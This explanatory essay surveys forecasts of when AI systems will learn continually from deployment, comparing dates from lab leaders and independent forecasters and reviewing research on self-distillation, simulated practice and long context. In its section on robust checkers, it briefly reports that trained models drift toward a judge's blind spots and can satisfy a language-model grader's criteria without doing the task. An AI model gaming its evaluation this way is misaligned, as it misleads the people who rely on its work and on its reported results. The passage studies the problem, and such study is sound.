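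Benchmark scores rise through many small improvements, so falling short by a third usually means reaching the target a little later. A research advance, however, may never happen. If nobody builds a judge that models can't fool on subjective work, the second row will be delayed indefinitely, rather than by seven months or a year.

Daily updates need no new discovery. Cursor already updates Composer more often than OpenBrain updates Agent-2, using customers' reactions. A leading lab could do the same with a general-purpose model if it thought the gains were worth the cost and the repeated safety testing. Whether this happens depends far more on that judgment than on how fast benchmark scores rise.

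Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the conversion even when using it for its intended purpose. In February 2026, the simple sum put the period from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected training computation and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. A similar correction would make the dates in the table roughly six months to a year later.

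People outside the labs may also be unable to check the prediction in January 2027, because it concerns Agent-2, an unreleased model inside a secretive company. A real lab could be updating an internal model every day while the weights of its public models stayed frozen, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings suggest that outsiders would see little of this.

### After August 2026

The August grade was still the latest in late November 2026. The AI Futures Project's list of posts had no newer timelines update, and the most recent entry, posted on 2 October, was Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The August update forecasts dates for coding automation, expert-level AI and superintelligence, but not for online learning.

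Kokotajlo returned to the subject in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He called data inefficiency the strongest remaining candidate for a barrier to AI progress, but thought it mattered less for AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. This is close to the published scenario, in which OpenBrain makes up for inefficient learning with more practice.

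The project's newer scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is of little help with the date. It presents a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, so its dates shouldn't be read as a revised forecast. In the story, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan doesn't mention continual learning, so it gives no reason to think they now expect that sooner or later.

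The plan treats training models and serving customers differently, a distinction that learning from deployment would blur. As 80,000 Hours summarises it, companies would publish what happens in the data centres that train leading models, while what happens in those that serve customers would stay private. That division is easy to enforce while models' weights are frozen in use. If models learned from customers as they worked, the private data centres would be doing training too.

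## Comparing the forecasts of lab insiders and independent forecasters

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company updates its best model's weights every day from January 2027. People at real AI companies have given dates nearly as early for continual learning, while other forecasts run into the 2030s and beyond. Much of this gap arises because the dates refer to different events.

### Anthropic's dates

On the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025, the host read out Patel's complaint that a model is stuck with the abilities it has on release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that "we already have maybe some evidence" that continual learning is easier than it looks (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He compared it to reasoning, which had seemed a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning overcame it. He gave no date or probability.

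Later accounts made the remark sound more certain. Transformer quoted it in January 2026 without the "maybe", and gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) turned it into a statement that the problem "will turn out to be not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas said on the No Priors podcast in December 2025 that continual learning would "probably" get solved in a satisfying way the following year. Both accounts also dropped his "probably", a word that could mean anything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty.

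Douglas didn't define "satisfying". According to gu-log, he also expected 2026 to bring the first trials of home robots, and other office workers to go through what programmers went through in 2025. Anthropic's goal for business customers that year was a "virtual co-worker" that joins a company's Slack channels and meetings. An agent with good notes could do that. Douglas's forecast has less than four weeks left. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning on the Dwarkesh Podcast site as not yet working.

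Amodei became more specific in February 2026, in an interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He saw a "good chance" that Anthropic would solve "a single model learning on the job" within a year or two, or by early 2027 to early 2028. Patel then asked when an AI with six months on the job would be as good a choice as a human video editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed one to two years, "maybe one to three". He called this a 50/50 hunch, but was 95 to 99% confident that it would happen within ten years.

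That answer can be compared more directly than most with Patel's June 2025 forecast, which used almost the same test. Patel gave even odds of AI passing it by 2032, while Amodei's even odds fall no later than early 2029. Part of the three-year difference arises because Patel's forecast covers all white-collar work and Amodei was answering about one editor.

The two men also imagine different ways of passing the test. Amodei's AI editor would read the earlier interviews, the audience's reactions and the edit history, and would ask Patel and his staff questions. It could do all of this inside its context window. Amodei named longer context as one of the ideas for solving continual learning, so his forecast could come true without a customer's work ever changing a model's weights.

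Amodei also doubts that continual learning is essential. He thinks pretraining, reinforcement learning and in-context learning may together be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for huge numbers of AIs with the abilities of Nobel laureates. In the 2025 interview he imagined ten million laureates who could never read a new textbook and thought they would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He gives no date for when deployment will become the main driver of improvement, since he expects most of AI's benefits to arrive without that change.

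### Karpathy, Sutskever and the other labs

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a much later date, but for a more demanding event. He told Patel that useful agents would take about a decade. Willison (2025) points out that Karpathy means agents that someone would hire as an employee or intern. Karpathy listed several things that current agents lacked, including intelligence, the ability to handle more than text, computer use and continual learning, and estimated that working through all of them would take that long.

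The date for continual learning alone should therefore be earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that progress on each of four problems is independent and there is an even chance of solving all four within ten years. Each problem then has, on average, about an 84% chance of being solved in that time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5). In reality, one advance might help with several problems, which would make the difference between the two probabilities smaller.

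Karpathy's estimate of a decade is an intuition. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he says that he has watched about 15 years of predictions turn out well or badly, that the problems are difficult but tractable, and that on average "it just feels like a decade to me". Transformer also quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. Nobody knows how often such papers appear, so this does not necessarily imply a shorter timeline.

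Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In that interview, also with Patel, he forecast that models that learn as people do and then become superhuman would arrive in five to twenty years, or between late 2030 and late 2045. One chapter of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* is titled "SSI's model will learn from deployment", so he does expect deployment to matter. But *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* criticizes him for offering no evidence for his dates. His range is also so wide that it rules out little except the next few years.

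Public dates from Google and OpenAI are scarce. gu-log writes that Google DeepMind researchers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, also named 2026 as the year for continual learning, but it doesn't identify them. Ali Behrouz, a Google researcher and lead author of the research behind the company's Hope design, was more doubtful. Transformer reports that when an investor asked him how far the work went towards continual learning, he said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". The host of the Big Technology Podcast said that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks human-level AI might need a couple of new techniques.

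### Whether Patel changed his mind

Patel has written about the subject four times in 14 months. On 2 June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as a human does. He expected a broken early version to come first and give plenty of warning. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast on 2 December 2025, he expected a first version in 2026 and the human level five to ten years later, between 2031 and 2036. This is roughly the same as his June forecast.

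The third essay, dated 26 June 2026, sketches a late 2027 in which AI improves mainly through deployment. An AI works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If it gets a thumbs up, the shared model absorbs what the AI learned that week. The model gets better at tasks close to those it could already do, and the next round of work extends its abilities a little further. An AI could do all this and still learn much more slowly than a new employee, so the essay does not withdraw the 2032 date, which is for a different milestone.

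Patel's views shifted in other ways, though. In June 2025, he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. A year later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he listed several methods that seemed likely to work and doubted that model design was the bottleneck.

He also changed where he placed deployment in the order of events. In the December 2025 essay, he called continual learning the main driver of improvements "atop AGI", meaning after human-level AI, which he expected within a decade or two. In the June 2026 essay, he expects experience from deployment to be the main driver by the end of 2027. He does not mention the difference. He may have meant two separate stages, but the simpler reading is that he now expects deployment to dominate much earlier than he did.

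His view of the returns has also changed. In December 2025, he expected them to diminish, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, while the millionth would see little that the others had missed. In August 2026, he wrote that the returns to being ahead "will accelerate" once deployment becomes part of training, because the best model attracts more users and harder work. The two claims are compatible if harder work keeps supplying new lessons. If the December argument is stronger, deployment might supply most of the improvement for a year or so and then a smaller share.

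Patel attached no probability to the 2027 sketch. He introduced it by asking what continual learning "might" look like, and the August essay, published six weeks later, uses "if" when it mentions usage becoming the main source of improvement. The sketch describes a possible path, so it does not belong on a chart beside his even-odds date of 2032.

### Forecasters who expect notes to be enough

Some independent writers think the question will mostly go away. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted in February 2026 that context and skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of task, would largely solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. He argues that companies release better models every few months, and that customers can move notes to each new model. Anything they had trained into the old model's weights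 would have to be trained into the new one from scratch, or they would have to stay one model behind.

He had already rejected Patel's essay-writing example in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. When a model forgot what it had learned about Patel's style, he called that "a Skill Issue", slang for a problem caused by the user's lack of skill.

The policy writer Dean Ball came round to a similar view that February, after using new coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was planning a project for him, it pointed out that he'd had trouble preparing data for the same tool on an unrelated project two months earlier, and planned around it. Ball thought a software engineer might take weeks or months on the job to learn that kind of lesson. Coding is a favourable case because most of what happened on a past project is still in the files. Samuel Hammond, another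 commentator, argued that continual learning would add little beyond in-context learning as long as smarter base models kept arriving every few months.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made an earlier version of this argument in August 2025. He expected models to seem "magical" at picking up context by about early 2027. He did not think they would learn as humans do, but he thought users would be unable to tell the difference.

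These forecasts are evidence against private weights for each customer becoming widespread. They are much weaker evidence about whether deployment will become the main source of AI improvement, since developers could still train the next model on sessions pooled across customers. The steady supply of new base models that Hammond describes could itself depend on such data.

Vladimir Nesov, another independent commentator, thinks a nearly endless context window with little loss of quality is more likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027 than the ability to do well from the first day in an unfamiliar job. He considers the second much harder, thinks it would take reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things a particular agent deals with, and gives no date for it. He also expects the first products sold as continual learning to change perhaps a hundredth as many weights as a full update would, so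 that companies can still serve many customers together. He thinks the extra revenue from these products might be modest.

Under his division, Douglas and Patel could both be right about 2026. If a lab released a model with a very large, reliable context window that December, Douglas could say the problem had been solved in a satisfying way, and Patel could say the model was the early version he had predicted.

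The essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (October 2025) treats long-term memory as the only gap between current models and human-level AI that needs a breakthrough, and is least certain about when that gap will close. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory. The essay suggests that the breakthrough might be a standard one, comparable in difficulty to o1-preview, the OpenAI model that introduced long reasoning before an answer, but it leaves the date open.

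### Surveys and markets

The small 2026 survey of AI safety researchers asked how likely it was that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Five of the seven people who answered put the probability below 50%, and three put it below 30%. One commented that it would take 10 to 15 years. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest answer was 70 percentage points above the lowest.

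The majority is weak evidence of what specialists think, because only seven people answered. Even if the seven had been a random sample of specialists, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 29% to 96%. In fact, the organisers chose whom to ask, and the named respondents were PhD students, fellows and staff at safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. None of them worked at a company that trains leading models.

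Four of six respondents also thought the first transformative AIs would more likely than not be continual learners. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do the work in most full-time jobs, or in jobs that pay over half the world's wages. Anyone who gave both majority answers probably expects transformative AI to take more than three years, or to appear before it spreads widely.

Larger panels haven't forecast when AI will improve mainly by learning from its own work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Its early results cover the size of AI's effects on society by 2040, which most experts expect to be large, but not when AI will learn from deployment. Manifold's two questions are about whether a model that learns by updating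 its weights will be in the chatbot top ten by 2028 and whether there will be a "significant advance" in 2026, not about when such learning will become the main source of improvement.

### The dates side by side

This table groups the forecasts by event, from the least demanding versions of learning to the main-driver milestone.

| Event | Forecaster and date of forecast | Timing | Odds given |
|---|---|---|---|
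| Notes, skills and context prove good enough | Mowshowitz, February 2026 | Clear by the end of 2026 | None |
| Nearly endless context | Nesov, undated | 2026 or 2027 | None |
| Labs release something they call continual learning | Patel, December 2025 | 2026 | "Probably" |
| Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | Douglas, December 2025 | 2026 | "Probably" |
| Continual learning solved | Amodei, July 2025 | No date | None |
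| Continual learning solved | Amodei, February 2026 | By early 2027 or early 2028 | "Good chance" |
| Long-term memory solved | *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, October 2025 | One breakthrough away | None |
| A leading company updates weights daily | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | January 2027 | None (Kokotajlo later gave flexible online learning 50% by the end of 2028) |
| Continual-learning agents are widespread | Survey of researchers, 2026 | Within three years | Below 50% from 5 of 7 |
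| AI matches a human editor after six months | Amodei, February 2026 | Early 2027 to early 2029 | About 50%, and 95–99% within ten years |
| AI learns any white-collar job as a human does | Patel, June 2025 | By 2032 | 50% |
| Human-level continual learning | Patel, December 2025 | About 2031 to 2036 | "May" |
| An agent someone would hire as an employee | Karpathy, October 2025 | About 2035 | None |
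| AI learns like a human, then becomes superhuman | Sutskever, November 2025 | 2030 to 2045 | None |
| Deployment is the main way AI improves | Patel, June 2026 | End of 2027 | None |

Forecasts of an early or partial solution mostly fall between 2026 and 2028, whether they come from lab insiders or independent forecasters. Most of the disagreement is about human-like learning, for which the dates range from 2027 to the 2040s. Only one forecast is explicitly about deployment becoming the main driver of improvement, and it has no probability attached.

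### What insiders know and what they sell

Anthropic's staff may well know things that outsiders don't. In a July 2025 interview, Amodei mentioned evidence about continual learning without describing it, and when the host later asked why Claude was so good at code, he said that the company didn't discuss that externally. gu-log's post suggests that the company's predictions might be previews of work it has already done. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it, so they can't tell a forecast based on unpublished results from an overconfident one.

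The forecasters' incentives don't all favor hype. Anthropic sells models with frozen weights, so it benefits if customers believe that continual learning will come soon, and also if they believe they can manage without it. Amodei made both claims in the same interview. By contrast, Sutskever's company is a bet that more research is needed, so a long timeline for human-like learning fits its pitch. Patel hosts a podcast and has no model to sell, but he has called continual learning his hobby horse. None of this shows that any of their dates are wrong.

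Patel tested Amodei's sincerity by asking why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if such capable AI was so close. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in money. Anthropic started 2026 with about $10 billion in annualised revenue, which had been growing tenfold a year. If it bought a trillion dollars of computing power a year for late 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Its spending therefore reflects his doubts about sales more than any doubts about the technology.

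In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years it would be hard to distinguish an AI from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had happened, but said he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't. A forecast that continual learning will be "solved" could also come true without the effects people expect.

Douglas's record is harder to judge. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said progress in software engineering had roughly matched his expectations from the year before, while computer use had lagged. He was relying on memory, and Patel said he wished they had recorded their predictions.

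### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were mostly the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18 months.

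The forecasts were much too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was about $65 billion by September, compared with the roughly $50 billion it would have reached at the tenfold growth rate that Amodei was afraid to bet on.

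AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher on company leaders. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, it marked four as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and one by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that agents would join the workforce that year. The site has no named author and deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five is a very small sample. It also gives the same grade to a prediction that came true several months late and one that never came true, so Todd's "slightly too optimistic" and the ledger's "missed" can describe the same forecast.

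Todd's rule can move the insiders' dates, but it supports two different sums. The delay might grow in proportion to the forecast, up to three times the original period, or it might be a fixed lag of up to 12 months:

| Forecast | Latest date as stated | With a lag of 12 months | At three times the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas: continual learning solved | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
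| Amodei: continual learning solved | February 2028 | February 2029 | February 2032 |
| Amodei: matches a human editor | February 2029 | February 2030 | February 2035 |

Todd's evidence covers at most 18 months, so it can't show whether a forecast of several years should be adjusted by a fixed lag or by a delay that grows in proportion to its length. With a fixed lag, Amodei's adjusted forecast for a good AI editor is still about two years earlier than Patel's forecast for human-like learning in general. With a proportional delay, Amodei's latest date falls after Patel's 2032.

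The same scoring suggests that outsiders' dates should move earlier. Patel wrote in December 2025 that by 2030 he expected labs to have made significant progress on continual learning and to have started earning hundreds of billions of dollars. Revenue is well ahead of that forecast, but it came from models whose weights were still frozen in use, so the faster growth is weak evidence that continual learning will also come early.

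Todd blamed his own misses partly on not trusting the faster trend in benchmark scores since 2024, and his forecasts improved once he trusted it. Forecasters have no such trend for learning from deployment, because companies don't publish how much of their models' improvement comes from it. Forecasts of slow change were sometimes right too. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

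Mathematics gives the strongest reason to doubt long timelines for research breakthroughs. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. But a program can check a proof, while most of what an AI would have to learn on the job can't be checked that way.

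## Testing the technical assumptions behind the dates

Mathematics suits AI training because answers can be checked and because a model can attempt the same problem ten thousand times. An employee usually gets one attempt at each piece of work and a few comments on it. The early dates for learning on the job depend on AI companies finding a way to train models on so little, or a way to avoid needing to.

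### How little one job teaches

Patel estimates that current training is a millionth as sample-efficient as a human. Suppose a new video editor gets 40 useful corrections a day, or 5,000 in six months. A model that learned a millionth as much from each would learn less in those six months than a person learns from one correction, about 0.5% as much. If training were a thousand times more efficient than Patel estimates, the model would still learn only as much in six months as a person learns from five corrections.

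Companies whose models already learn from live use combine data from all their users to teach the model one thing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel writes that he hasn't seen models learn different things for different users in this way, because one person's sessions supply too little data. The same models adapt after a few examples within a session, but getting that quick learning into the weights is difficult.

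Greenblatt, replying to Patel's first essay, thought reinforcement learning could work much as people learn at work. In his view, people mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust. He named two things current AIs do worse than people. One is judging their own work correctly, even while they are training to score well on that judgement. The other is sample efficiency, which includes working out what caused a success or failure.

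A checker needs to be "robust" because training changes the work it has to judge. Even if it judges 95% of ordinary work correctly, training will reward whatever it approves, so the model drifts towards the mistakes it misses. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that language models can exploit these mistakes especially easily. When the checker is another language model following written criteria, an agent can find wording that satisfies the criteria without doing the task.

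Greenblatt thinks both deficits are matters of degree and that AIs are improving on both. When a reader asked for the best evidence that reinforcement learning is becoming more sample-efficient, he replied that there wasn't great public evidence. He inferred progress from the companies' incentives, from the many papers that report better methods, and from signs that smarter models learn more from each example.

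Even if the gap in sample efficiency is only a matter of degree, closing it could take a long time. A millionfold gap would take 20 years to close if sample efficiency doubled every year, or six if it grew tenfold every year. Greenblatt's argument that no discovery is needed therefore doesn't supply a date. He also expects companies to make up for much of the gap with extra computation and practice.

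### Work that nobody can replay

Practice makes up for poor sample efficiency only if the model can repeat the task. Patel calls such tasks "grindable". To teach a model to add a feature to a program, a company can give each of a thousand copies of the model an identical copy of the program. It can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

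Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why AI has been slow to learn to operate ordinary software, even though the results are easy to check. He also names causes such as a shortage of good visual training data and the size of video, which takes up about a million tokens an hour. Companies can build imitations of Slack or Gmail for AIs to practice on. This is laborious now, but he expects it to become much easier once AIs can write accurate copies themselves.

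He sees no such remedy for running a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. The result arrives months or years later, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

The labs are betting that practice on enough replayable tasks will produce a general ability that carries over to these areas. Patel calls this an open question. His evidence against the bet is a remark by Amodei that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, though Patel admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark is about text length, so it is weak evidence on whether skill at coding carries over to politics.

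### Learning from an experienced copy

Patel discusses on-policy self-distillation more than any other proposal. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model plays both roles, but the teacher has a whole work session in its context window while the student is given only the task. "On-policy" means the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them token by token. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), this can work because a model with extra information, such as a worked solution or a failed test, can sometimes judge an answer better than it could write one without that information.

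At each position in the student's answer, let P be the student's probability for a possible next token and Q the teacher's. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = sum over possible tokens of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

added up over all positions. The loss is zero when the two models agree.

Suppose a client prefers "5 December" to "December 5". After "The interview is on", the plain model gives "December" a probability of 90% and "5" a probability of 10%. The experienced copy, which has spent a week with the client, gives them 5% and 95%. The loss at this position is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.95), or about 2.4. If training moves the plain model to 30% and 70%, the loss falls to about 0.3. Where the client's taste makes no difference, the two copies give the same probabilities, so those positions add nothing to the loss.

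Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, this method gives the model feedback on every token and doesn't need a program to check the finished work. It is also better than training the model to predict the session's transcript, since people don't get good at a job by remembering every word of their working day.

However, the student learns whatever the experienced copy learned during the session, including mistakes. If that copy wrongly concluded that the client likes long introductions, training would put the error into the weights. Greenblatt's self-checking problem therefore arises during the session instead. In Patel's sketch of 2027, the main safeguard is the user's thumbs up at the end of the week.

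### Tests of self-distillation

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of self-distillation on a model with seven billion parameters. In one test, the model had to learn about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It scored zero at the start. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions entirely correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. A copy that could read the right article scored 91%. The gap between the two training methods was wider on indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid, where self-distillation scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%.

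The model then learned to answer science questions, use software tools and reason about medicine, one skill at a time. It kept the earlier skills with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training moved to the next. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning. It did worse than fine-tuning in a three-billion-parameter model but beat it by four points at seven billion parameters and seven points at 14 billion, which suggests that large commercial models might benefit more.

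Shenfeld and colleagues, though, gave the teacher expert demonstrations and left learning from noisy examples and user conversations to future work. An AI at work has mostly its own attempts and people's reactions to them. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used a model's own past solutions. They report higher accuracy than competing methods on mathematics, text-based games and specialist tasks, with less damage to other abilities.

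Deployment adds a practical obstacle, since an AI company can't rerun a customer's systems during training. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by cutting each recorded session at every point where the model had to respond. During training, the model writes only the next response from each point, so it doesn't need the customer's system.

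*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar idea in the experiment closest to work experience. An agent attempted each of 749 software tasks several times and saw the results of its tools and tests. The record for one task typically exceeded 80,000 tokens. The teacher read this record and wrote a better next step for each point in it, and the student trained on those steps.

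| Version of the model | Software tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 5.3% |
| Trained directly on the transcripts | 8.0% |
| Trained with ordinary reinforcement learning | 17.7% |
| Trained on the teacher's improved steps | 51.4% |
| Experience kept in the context window | 76.4% |

The distilled model kept 65% of the gain from experience without the record of that experience in its context. Reinforcement learning achieved much less, despite using 9.6 times as many attempts. In six text-adventure games, distillation kept 93% of the gain, and reinforcement learning again did worse, despite using 57 times as many attempts. This is good evidence that weight updates can be far more sample-efficient than they are in standard training.

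More computation replaced some of the missing experience. When the teacher wrote 16 versions of its improved steps for each recorded attempt instead of one, the share of the gain kept rose from 32% to 65%, with no new attempts at the tasks.

However, the 51.4% is for tasks the model had practised. On 494 new software tasks, its score rose only from 4.6% to 8.8%. It gained 4.3 points on tasks from projects or software libraries it had worked with, and 4.2 points on tasks from unfamiliar projects. An employee who had spent months in one company's code would probably do better there than elsewhere. The model seems to have learned some general habits and the solutions to particular problems, but little that helped with new kinds of work in familiar code.

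### What the student can't learn, and what it forgets

Self-distillation has a known weakness, which Patel describes in a footnote. If the student makes a mistake early in its answer, the rest follows from that mistake, and the teacher's feedback on the rest is of little use. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher rewrite the faulty parts, so that the student trains on a corrected answer that still resembles its own.

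*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem begins even earlier. The study sorted mathematics problems by how often a plain model solved them in 128 attempts. On-policy training worked well on problems that the model usually solved. On problems that it never solved, the teacher did much better with its extra information, but the student barely improved. A student trained on the teacher's answers improved substantially.

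This happens because the teacher can mark only what the student writes. Suppose a good solution takes four unfamiliar steps and the student takes each of the first three 10% of the time. Only one attempt in a thousand gets far enough for the teacher to help with the fourth. The student therefore has to learn the steps in order, and longer solutions take longer to learn. Hao and colleagues confirmed this with invented facts, such as the name of a made-up person's coach. The on-policy student learned four-token answers first and 32-token answers last, while the student that copied the teacher learned answers of all lengths quickly.

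Gou and colleagues also tried an on-policy version on two of their games. It kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the gain, while their main method kept 96.7% and 98.4%. This matters for the forecasts because the most valuable lessons at work often involve things the model can't yet do. To address this, Hao and colleagues find the passage where the student goes wrong and have the teacher rewrite only that. Their method beat the strongest competing methods by 2.65% to 7.46%, depending on the type of task. For the mathematics and coding problems, though, the feedback was a reference solution, which most office work doesn't have.

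The evidence on forgetting conflicts. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, comparing a form of self-distillation with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that gives each answer a single score. Self-distillation learned faster at first, reaching 56% in mathematics against 45% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34%, barely above its starting level, and its score on tool use, learned one stage earlier, was under 10%. A version with a fast-changing teacher fell to near zero. GRPO finished above its starting level in every category.

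Shenfeld and colleagues' model kept its skills over three stages, and the difference may come partly from the teachers. Theirs read an expert's example for each question, while the teacher in the method that Wang and colleagues tested learns from feedback. The settings also matter. In an experiment on mathematics alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the quickly changing teacher with one that they updated only at intervals, and the average score across five tests rose from 65% to 72%. Some of the forgetting may therefore be an engineering problem.

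Two of the problems Wang and colleagues found are harder to fix with engineering. Learning new material did the most damage to abilities somewhat related to it, and workplaces are full of jobs that are similar but not identical. GRPO, the method that best preserved old skills, is also the one that needs a checkable result, so the companies may have to choose between preserving old skills and learning from work that can't be checked.

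### Practising in a simulated workplace

A model could also build a simulation of its job and practise there, which Patel calls "dreaming" and considers much more speculative. He bases the idea on EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from two hours of play by taking dozens of imagined steps for each step in the real game. Patel imagines that a user could end a session with a command that makes the model use a huge amount of computation to practise, based on that user's work. The model would then learn much more from the user's few real examples.

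Alibaba's Qwen Team published *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model trained to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions. The team used it to simulate 4,000 variations of a small pool of recorded office-style tasks. After practising on them, an agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of real tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. Using a general-purpose model as the simulator produced almost no gain, so the simulator's accuracy mattered.

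Practice in a plain simulation did not help on tasks that use many connected software tools. Scores on one test fell from 32.4 to 31.5, but rose to 36.1 when the Qwen Team gave the simulator detailed instructions about the hidden state of the system, what should go wrong and what counted as success. The team concluded that the starting information is the bottleneck. It wrote these instructions from real sessions that an automatic check had confirmed as successful. To simulate a new job, an AI would already need to know how the company works, which is what it is trying to learn.

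Agents sometimes learn more from practising in simulated environments than in real ones. The Qwen Team's search agent scored 50.3% after practising in invented worlds, including one in which 430 people had moved to Mars, and 45.6% after practising with a live search engine. The agent had to search in the invented worlds because it couldn't already know the answers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a similar result on office tasks and suggests that simulated environments may give cleaner feedback than real ones. Both results concern general skills, such as searching well, and neither shows an agent learning how one particular office works.

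Long simulations also accumulate errors. If each simulated response is 98% likely to be right, the chance that 100 in a row are right is 13%. Gou and colleagues saw this effect in a detective game. Simulated runs of up to 100 decisions kept 19% of the gain from experience, runs of two decisions kept 68%, and a method with no simulated responses kept 87%.

In a simpler kind of dreaming, a model writes its own study material. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a model did this after reading a passage, then answered questions without the passage. It scored 48.9% with this step and 35.7% without it, while the untrained model scored 31.9%. The training rewarded material that improved the test results of a copy of the model, so it still needed a test that someone could mark.

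Richard Sutton and Silver argued that experience will become the main source of improvement, and Sutton rejects simulation as a substitute for it. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a model has to keep correcting itself against the real world. The Qwen Team's results support a milder version of this view. The team got more use out of real records by adding simulation, but this worked badly when the simulator had too little real information.

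### Keeping the whole job in context

If weights learn so slowly, a company might give the model a larger context window instead of updating them. Patel objects to the memory this requires. To use a piece of text, a model stores numbers for each token, known as the KV cache. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each of its 80 layers, or about 320 KB per token.

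Its weights hold much less for each token of training text. The model has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and trained on 15 trillion tokens, so

70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

and, since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits,

2.6 million ÷ 0.075 ≈ 35 million.

The context window therefore uses about 35 million times as much memory per token as the weights do. If the video editor's job produces 500,000 tokens of transcripts, drafts and comments a day, six months of it would fill about 20 terabytes for one customer, almost 150 times the size of the model.

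The ratio doesn't measure how much a model learns in each way. If Meta had trained the same model on half as much text, the ratio would have halved without any change to the context window. Patel also points to designs that compress the stored numbers or look up only some of them.

Written notes avoid most of the memory problem. Text takes very little space to store, and the model needs the much larger set of numbers only for the notes it is reading. Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, describes the approach as using long contexts, putting all useful feedback in an instruction file, and turning any section that grows too long into a separate skill file.

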